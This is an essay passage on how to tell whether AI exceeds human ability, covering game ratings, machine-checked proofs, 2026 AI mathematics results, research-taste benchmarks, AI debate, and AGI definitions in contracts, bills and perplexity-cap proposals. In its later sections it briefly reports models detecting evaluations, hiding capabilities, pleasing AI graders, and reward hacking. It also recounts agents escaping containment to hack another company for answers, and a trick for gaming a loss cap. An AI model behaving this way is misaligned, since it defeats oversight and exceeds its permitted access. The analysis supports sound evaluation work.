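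Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have had about a 19% chance of doing at least that well, so the match left some doubt about which was stronger. A newer version removed that doubt around New Year 2017 by winning 60 fast online games against leading players and losing none. That record is consistent with a true win rate of about 94% or more.

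Experts judged single moves much less reliably. In its second game against Lee, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play so early. Commentators first took it for a mistake, but it later helped AlphaGo win. AlphaGo had estimated, from its training on human games, that a person would choose the move about one time in 10,000.

Near the end of the first game of their 1997 match, Deep Blue made a rook move that Garry Kasparov couldn't explain, and his team concluded that the program had looked extraordinarily far ahead. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the program had picked the move at random because of a bug. An observer weaker than the player often can't tell whether a strange move is brilliant or meaningless until the game is over.

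### A rating for the margin

Good and Bostrom both require a superintelligence to exceed people by a wide margin. In games, the rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo measures margins. It predicts player A's average score against player B from their ratings, R_A and R_B, counting a draw as half a point:

Expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Suppose A has a rating of 2,800 and B has 2,400. The exponent is −400/400 = −1, so A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over 100 games, A should score about 91 points and B about 9. After each game, the system changes each player's rating by a fixed multiple of the difference between their actual and expected scores. If the multiple is 10, A gains 0.9 rating points for a win and loses 9.1 for a defeat.

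Ratings can rise far above the human range because machines can play each other. If one program scores 91% against the world champion, and a second program scores 91% against the first, the second program's rating is about 800 points above the champion's. It should score 99% against the champion, and researchers can estimate this without having the two play.

This calculation treats playing strength as a single quantity, which is only roughly true. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any professional. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could easily beat the new program. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, then learnt its strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without a computer's help. A rating far above the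 champion's reflects results against the usual opponents, so the program may still have a weakness that a weaker player can exploit.

### Finding and checking

Outside games, the closest equivalent to a win is an answer that is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose someone has 60 large numbers and wants to know which of them, if any, add up to a certain total. There are 2⁶⁰ possible selections, or roughly a billion billion. A computer that tried a billion every second could take 36 years. But if a machine produces a selection, a person with a calculator can check it in at most 59 additions.

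Some methods are faster than trying every possibility, but nobody knows one that stays fast as such puzzles grow. Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps is at most polynomial, which means it grows like n² or n³ rather than 2ⁿ, where n is how many numbers the puzzle contains. With 60 numbers, n³ is 216,000. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose answers can be checked fast can also be solved fast. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, but the question was still open in late November 2026.

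A correct answer doesn't show superhuman ability if a person could have found it just as easily, so the observer also needs a human baseline. *FrontierMath*, from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, includes a set of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can verify. Estimates of how long people would need to solve them, working full time, range from one to four weeks for some problems to three to ten years for others. The need for automatic checking also affects which problems are chosen, and the pilot set leans towards combinatorics and number theory because Epoch AI found the most suitable problems there.

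### A weak verifier and a strong prover

Computer scientists have answered a precise version of the question of how much a weak judge can learn by questioning a much stronger mind that it doesn't trust. In an interactive proof, an idea Shieber borrowed to defend the Turing test, a verifier with limited time questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The prover must be able to convince the verifier if its claim is true, but must almost always fail if the claim is false, whatever strategy it uses.

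A colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him. A friend tells him that one is red and the other green. To test this, the man tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls behind his back, then shows them again and asks his friend whether he swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, his friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the man can be confident that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference himself.

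In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that a verifier that runs in polynomial time and can make random choices can use this method to check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This holds even if solving the problem would take an astronomical time. One example is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in Hex, on a board of any size.

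The prover turns its claim into a series of statements about polynomials, and the verifier tests them at random points instead of following the winning strategy through all its branches. Two different polynomials of degree 10 can agree at no more than 10 points, so if the verifier picks one of a billion points at random, a false polynomial passes the test at most one time in 100 million.

So a judge doesn't have to be as clever as the mind it judges. But the theorem covers only questions that can be stated with mathematical precision, so it doesn't apply to whether an economic policy is wise.

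### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, shows how much harder finding a proof can be in practice than checking one. In the informal version that Aaronson (2026) gives in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the number of primes up to n is very close to what it would be if each whole number x had a chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime, and the error never grows much faster than the square root of n. Up to a million, this rule predicts about 78,627 primes. The true number is 78,498, so the error is 129, well below 1,000, the square root of a million.

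On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's Claude models. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, rather than as an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean code than people had written in total.

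A day later, the communities of people who use and develop Lean and Mathlib, its library of definitions and theorems, certified the proof in a joint statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The hypothesis in the code has to be the real one. Alpöge used a statement that was already in Mathlib and that experts had examined.
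2. The code has to compile without errors. Dozens of people got it to do so on their own machines.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not a similar-looking one. Two independent tools compared them and found an exact match.
4. Every step has to be valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

Mathematicians had been looking for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis for 167 years, but checking the Lean proof took minutes. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one checker needed about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another needed 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64.

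The checkers are programs too, and a machine clever enough to find a proof might instead find a bug in the checker. Aaronson notes that bugs in Lean's core have let people prove that 0 = 1. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports a short spike in newly found bugs in 2026, because AI models had become very good at finding them. He responded by building con-leche, the faster of the two checkers above, which has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked. A fake proof would have had to get past several unrelated checkers, including the formally verified con-leche, so the result is as secure as any in mathematics.

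People still don't understand the proof. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) said that nobody could claim to understand the document or be responsible for it. It also said that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty, an objection that the certification largely answered within hours. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas. But observers don't have to wait for those ideas to judge whether the machine can do something people couldn't.

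It is harder to say how much the machine contributed. According to Torres, Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, so the proof is evidence of what an expert and a model can do together. The models were also improving quickly. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August a staff member had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis, which is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on one line. Claude failed, but it raised the share proved to lie there from 41.6% to 67.2%.

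### Permanents, polyhedra and signatures

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). According to Herbst's *167 Years, Then a Week* (2026), computer scientists had treated this question as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

The question concerns two numbers calculated from a square table. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each formula contains about 2.4 billion billion products. The determinant's minus signs allow shortcuts that reduce the work to a few thousand steps. The new theorem rules out computing the permanent with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. Failing to find a shortcut doesn't show that none exists, so the only convincing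 evidence is a proof, and both companies supplied versions for Lean.

OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture followed on 24 November. The conjecture concerns how many edges you must walk along to get from one corner of a flat-sided shape to another. On a cube, three are always enough. The conjecture held that, in any number of dimensions, the most you could ever need grows only polynomially with the number of sides and dimensions. The mathematician Francisco Santos disproved a stricter version in 2010 with a shape in 43 dimensions, but left the polynomial version open. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), counts it as one of the two big open problems in her field. OpenAI released a solution to the other one, also on 24 November.

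Cryptography tests an AI against human experts, because the designers of a cryptographic scheme have already tried to make it unbreakable. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Finding it took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

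Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 cuts the attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. A computer that performs a trillion steps a second would need about ten billion billion years for the first and seven months for the second. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. This is good evidence that the attack worked, since they had strong reason to defend the system. The two-year review is a weaker human baseline than the 167 years of work on the Riemann hypothesis, because we don't know how many experts looked hard for this kind of attack.

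### Counting solved problems

A few famous successes could be lucky picks from many attempts, so the failures matter too. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems OpenAI had posed to the model at about 4,000. OpenAI said it had fully solved 63% of the 372, which is about 6% of all the problems it tried. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. A 6% success rate is low, but specialists had left these problems open, and the average result took roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

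*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the broadest count, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. AI, or people with a great deal of AI help, solved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months before December 2026. That is more than were solved in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. At most 31 solutions in those 34 years is less than one a year, so the recent rate is at least 70 times the earlier average.

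Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. The analysis therefore found no support for the idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which sometimes need only a long search.

The number of mentions measures how famous a problem is, not how difficult, and the count doesn't separate the machine's contribution from that of its human partners. Still, the comparison is unusually fair, because every mathematician had access to the same problems, often for decades. Some of the problems were also extremely hard. In September an internal OpenAI model settled a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes it as only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved.

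This measure is becoming less useful. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned in September that AI was using up the good open problems faster than people could replace them. Some questions, such as the 10^(10^10)th digit of pi, are easy to ask but would teach us nothing if answered. He compared the situation to a country running short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. At the recent pace, the remaining 68 problems on the list would last about a year. If the pace slowed, we couldn't tell whether the models had stopped improving or only the hardest problems were left.

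### Forecasts and results in the world

Most of what people want from intelligence, such as sound decisions about a company or an epidemic, cannot be checked mechanically, as a formal proof can. Outcomes can show whether a decision was good, but they take time to emerge and depend partly on luck.

The usual measure for forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If every event in a set has a true chance of 70%, a perfect forecaster says 70% each time and averages 0.21, while a rival who always says 60% averages 0.22. Because single outcomes vary so much, an observer would need about 320 independent questions just to have a 50% chance of showing that the first forecaster is better. For events ten years away, the observer would also have to wait ten years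 for the outcomes.

Investment returns are also a poor measure. Suppose an AI investor earns 10% a year on average while the market earns 8%, and its lead over the market typically varies by 15 percentage points from year to year. Distinguishing its skill from luck with the usual statistical confidence would take more than 200 years of results.

It is easier to show that a system exceeds human ability in fields where many predictions can be checked quickly against measurements. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) compared the AI system GraphCast with the leading conventional weather model on 1,380 measures, such as the temperature at a given height several days ahead. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of them. In the 2020 round of a contest for predicting the shapes of proteins, the organisers used structures that laboratories had determined but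 not yet published. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached a median score of 92 out of 100, far ahead of every other team. These tests are convincing because the systems had no access to the answers. Preparing such tests can take a lot of work, since a laboratory may need months to determine a single protein structure.

### Research that nobody can readily check

Choosing what to work on is one of the most valuable research skills, and perhaps the hardest to test. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tried to measure it in AI safety research. They had a Claude model write research proposals, and experienced researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements the researchers were strongly confident about, which left 92 pairs of proposals with an agreed favourite.

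A human researcher would pick the favourite in an estimated 77% of pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so in 60%. With 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 69%, so the model was clearly worse than the researchers and perhaps little better than chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, and found two newer models near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra below it. So these models showed no improvement on TASTE, although they came out in the same months as the mathematical results.

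TASTE can't reveal superhuman judgement, for much the same reason that the imitation game can't. Its correct answers are the preferences of human experts, so a judge with better taste than theirs would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. If the experts' favourite is really the better proposal in only 80% of pairs, a perfect judge would score 80%. A defender of the models could cite AlphaGo's 37th move as a case where a machine departed from expert judgement and was right, but superhuman judgement is unlikely to explain the scores of 2026. A perfect judge would score near 50% only if the experts' shared preferences had almost nothing to do with the quality of the research, which is hard to believe.

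Other researchers judged models' ideas by later events instead of expert opinion. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This test also favours ideas similar to those people have, since an excellent idea that nobody else had in 2026 would get no credit.

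Models do much better on questions that an experiment can settle. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each participant chose the experiments, and a separate program carried them out. The best expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to train faults such as deception out of small models. On public benchmarks, the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

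The same split appears in political science, where *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. If models improve fastest where a computer can check their answers, progress in mathematics is a poor guide to progress in choosing research questions.

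Interactive proofs suggest one way for a weak judge to assess a stronger system. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides who has won. Each system has an incentive to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't need to search for them. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where judges answered questions about a story they had not read. The judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after reading a debate.

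This is encouraging, but the judges had some facts they could rely on, because the debaters could quote the story and software confirmed that the quotations were real. Two systems arguing over which research programme will matter in twenty years would have no such text to quote.

### Models that recognise a test

Every test assumes that a system behaves much the same in it as elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic accepts that such suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, Help Net Security reported in November.

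A low score may understate a model's ability, because the model can hide what it can do. But a model can't fake a proof that several sound checkers accept, so results like this set a minimum for its ability, whatever it believed about its situation.

Marks for judgement and social skill are less reliable, because an examiner grades them by impression. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, and that seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would like. If so, a high mark from such a grader may reflect skill at pleasing graders more than judgement.

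### How much of Bostrom's definition the evidence covers

Machines have for years met the first clause of Bostrom's definition in chess and Go, where their performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans. By late 2026 they had also met it in solving mathematical problems that someone else had stated precisely. They solved more of these problems than humans, solved them faster, and solved harder ones, although experts guided some of the most famous results.

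The evidence doesn't satisfy the second clause, "virtually all domains of interest". The strongest results come from fields where a machine can check the answer. Elsewhere, the leading models still misread some simple pictures and choose between research proposals about as well as chance. The older objection that such systems can do only one thing no longer applies, though. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the language models behind the 2026 results can write proofs, attack a signature scheme and design experiments.

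Even in mathematics, the record covers only part of what mathematicians do. Riemann is famous for a question that shaped the subject for more than a century and a half. A machine that generated questions of that quality would exceed human ability in a different way from one that solved them, but observers might need decades to recognise it.

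## Definitions written into contracts, bills and company proposals, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, companies and legislators have written several definitions of AGI and superintelligence into contracts, draft laws and plans for limiting AI. A contract whose terms change when AGI arrives needs a date for that arrival, so it can't depend on a test that may take decades, such as mathematicians judging how good a machine's questions were. The people who apply these definitions also often gain or lose by the answer, while researchers comparing definitions rarely do.

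### OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This resembles Nilsson's employment test, but it weighs work by its value instead of counting jobs. If machines outperformed people in 60 of 100 occupations, but those 60 earned only 40% of all wages, the machines could do most jobs but not most of the valuable work. Prices also shift as machines improve. Clerks once earned a living by adding columns of figures, and hardly anyone would pay for that now, so an occupation can stop counting as economically valuable soon after a machine masters it.

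The definition of AGI began to matter financially when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been achieved. OpenAI could therefore deny its largest investor access to its best models by declaring that it had achieved AGI.

The companies later tied AGI to a sum of money. The programmer Simon Willison, in a history of the clause on his blog, quotes a report on documents that OpenAI gave to investors. Under the terms in those documents, OpenAI would achieve AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion in total.

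Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, but it is a poor measure of generality. Alphabet, which makes most of its money from advertising, earned about $100 billion in 2024, and nobody took that as a sign of AGI. A system that could do every job, meanwhile, might earn little if rivals sold equally good ones at cost. The clause also concerned what the systems *could* earn, so in a dispute the two companies would have been arguing about a forecast rather than past accounts.

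In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft revised their deal. OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would still last only until AGI, so a declaration remained valuable to OpenAI, though less than before.

*OpenAI has an AGI problem* describes OpenAI's incentive to announce AGI as early as possible, to regain control of its own technology, and Microsoft's incentive to slow the process down. Microsoft had a strong bargaining position because OpenAI needed its consent to become a for-profit company and stood to lose up to $10 billion if it did not complete the conversion by the end of the year.

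The panel dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest because, as TechRadar pointed out, OpenAI could no longer declare AGI on its own. But the announcement didn't name the experts or give them any criteria. They would have had to choose a human baseline themselves, and the choice of baseline is the main thing people disagree about. They could act only after OpenAI made a declaration, so they could block a premature declaration but not prevent a late one.

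The arrangement lasted about six months. By 27 April 2026 Willison was calling the AGI clause "now-deceased". When Brockman described GPT-6 Astra as AGI that September, Microsoft's rights apparently no longer depended on whether the model was AGI.

### The 2025 statement and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other prominent figures signed a public statement that described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes their demand for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signatories want the ban lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

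The conditions for ending the ban are vague, although the standard for the machine is demanding. The signatories did not say whether 70% of scientists would amount to a consensus, or which scientists to ask. A petition can be this vague, but a law with penalties for developers has to be more exact.

Sanders, a senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a member of the House of Representatives from Texas, announced such a law on 3 September 2026. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause other advanced development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to regulate the field, according to MeriTalk. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, give two ways in which a system can count as superintelligent:

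1. Its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it so that they do.
2. It is capable enough to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing the US government.

The first definition is much wider than the one in the 2025 statement. To meet it, a system only has to match people in a broad range of tasks, whereas the signatories were concerned with a machine that beats everyone at nearly everything. Most researchers would call a system that meets the first definition AGI.

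The magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence would cover existing systems, and reported that the ban extends to systems with listed "precursor" traits. According to Common Dreams, the prohibited capabilities include overthrowing human governments and subverting shutdown commands.

Going by the summary's wording, the criticism is largely right. The leading models of late 2026 already match an ordinary adult at most short text tasks, which is a broad range in any normal sense. The criticism holds even if a developer argues that "human performance" means that of the best specialists. The models do not match them at some tasks, such as choosing research proposals, but they have already beaten specialists in several fields, and the definition does not require a system to match people at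 everything. The clause about easy modification widens the definition further. Adding software that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was enough to bring it to a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, and most people would consider that an easy modification.

The bill's structure supports a narrower reading. Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause for other advanced AI. If today's best models were already superintelligent, the pause would apply to almost nothing. Courts generally avoid interpretations that make part of a law pointless. A judge might therefore conclude that the ban was meant for systems more capable than current models, though a company facing prosecution would probably not want to rely on this argument.

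Shutdown commands raise a similar difficulty. The sponsors' announcement referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A prosecutor could cite the incident as evidence that existing systems have the prohibited capability, although escaping containment is not the same as resisting shutdown.

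In September 2026 an executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, as reported in The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), so official usage does not clarify what "superintelligence" means. The sponsors could remove much of the uncertainty by saying which people count as the baseline and listing the domains.

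### A limit based on predicting text

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman proposed that the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

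Altman and Brockman suggested measuring perplexity, which OpenAI considers the "closest approximation of model IQ". But as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too dismissive, because the proposal did include something to measure.

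Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text it has not seen before. For a text of N words, the formula is:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)), summed over every word wᵢ

Here p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, based on the words before it. Models work with fragments of words, called tokens, but the calculation is the same. The quantity inside the outer brackets is the loss, so the loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity. Lower loss and perplexity mean better prediction.

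Suppose a model assigns the words in "Please sit down" probabilities of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, each based on the words before it. These multiply to 1/64. The cube root of that is 1/4, and its reciprocal, 4, is the perplexity. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. If it had given "down" a probability of only 1/1,000, the perplexity would have been about 32, so a single confident mistake can raise perplexity sharply.

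Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), eight days before Altman and Brockman's essay. He starts from the equivalence between predicting data and compressing it, which Zenil's team also used. He regards modern AI as mostly a way of using the intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor.

Predicting text well might require ability. For example, the text "347 × 29 =" continues with 10,063, and a model that cannot multiply will spread its probability over many wrong numbers. Similarly, predicting the line of code that fixes a bug may require understanding what the program is supposed to do. OpenAI measures its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training, so they cannot score well by memorising the answers.

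According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. These figures correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. Because the difference compounds with each token, a model with the lower loss gives the actual text of a 100-token passage a probability about ten billion times as high as GPT-3.5 does.

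The recent trend also suggests the measure tracks something important. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and about 0.156 a year after that. The faster decline came in the same year as the wave of mathematical results.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over much of that period, OpenAI's models more than doubled their AGI score on the scale devised by Hendrycks and colleagues. Perplexity alone would have shown almost none of this progress.

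Perplexity also has no human reference point, which is a problem for a limit on how far AI may exceed people. People's own scores can't provide one. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people predict the next token worse than even small language models do, so by this measure machines overtook us years ago, when they could do very little of our work. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A limit of 0.70, for example, therefore wouldn't make clear what the permitted models could do.

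*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists several problems that Pachocki himself acknowledged. One is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Any text has parts that can't be predicted, such as a password in a piece of code, so even a perfect model would have some loss. Without knowing how much, we can't tell how close a model is to perfect prediction.

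### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December and published his company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he considers the loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The main problem with a limit based on perplexity is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Developers later use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and successful work. Kaplan compared OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). A limit between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and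 allowed the more capable o3.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of this gap using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of these downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, capping perplexity would at best cut the pace of progress roughly in half. Ivanov warns that they may not, especially if a cap pushed companies to put all their effort into other kinds of training.

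Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing the training to worsen a model's loss without making the model less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in 100 contains a Z, and the model gives each of these a probability of one in ten billion. Its average loss rises by about 0.22, which is nearly the whole difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and the models that solved open problems. Such a model could still write good code and prove theorems, though some of its spelling would be odd.

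The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this may be more dangerous, because a model can learn to earn rewards in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks of this kind contributed to some recent incidents.

Companies' scores are also hard to compare, since each company measures the loss on its own code, and repetitive code is easier to predict. Even on the same text, the score depends on how a model splits it into tokens. If two models each have a total loss of 90 on a passage, the one that splits it into 100 tokens scores 0.90 and the one that splits it into 90 scores 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve the token problem, and an outside examiner could supply a common text.

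Kaplan argues convincingly against using perplexity as the only limit, but the measure still has some use. Larsen and colleagues think a cap would help, though less than other ways of slowing development, and could be part of a larger scheme. Kaplan would also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### How the criteria compare

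| Criterion | Evidence | Who decides | Incentive to misreport | Could a dispute be settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Share of valuable work that machines do better | OpenAI's board | OpenAI gains by declaring AGI early | Only with an agreed list of work and its value |
| Profit threshold (reported in 2024) | Ability to earn about $100 billion | OpenAI | OpenAI gains from high forecasts, Microsoft from low ones | Yes for past profits, no for earning power |
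| Expert panel (2025) | Whatever the experts accept | The panel, once OpenAI declares AGI | OpenAI gains from an early verdict, Microsoft from a late one | Yes, but with no published standard |
| Public statement (2025) | Performance on nearly all mental tasks; scientific and public opinion | Nobody named | Developers gain by overstating agreement on safety | Not without a threshold for consensus |
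| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Performance on a broad range of tasks; dangerous capabilities | Regulators and courts | Developers gain by understating ability | Yes, but the ruling is hard to predict |
| Perplexity limit (2026) | Loss on unseen text | Each company, using its own code | Developers gain by making the score worse | Yes, if outsiders can test the model |

The contract with Microsoft gave OpenAI a reason to exaggerate its models' abilities, while a ban or limit gives every developer a reason to understate them. Regulators enforcing a limit need to know the most a model can do, but understatement is harder to detect than exaggeration because a poor score does not show that the model lacks an ability.

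Kaplan also raised the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies, which Altman and Brockman did not mention. Evaluators with access to the model could test it on text they chose themselves, and train it a little further to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Either check would probably expose the Z trick. The evaluators would still need a limit to compare the results with, and Altman and Brockman have left society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.
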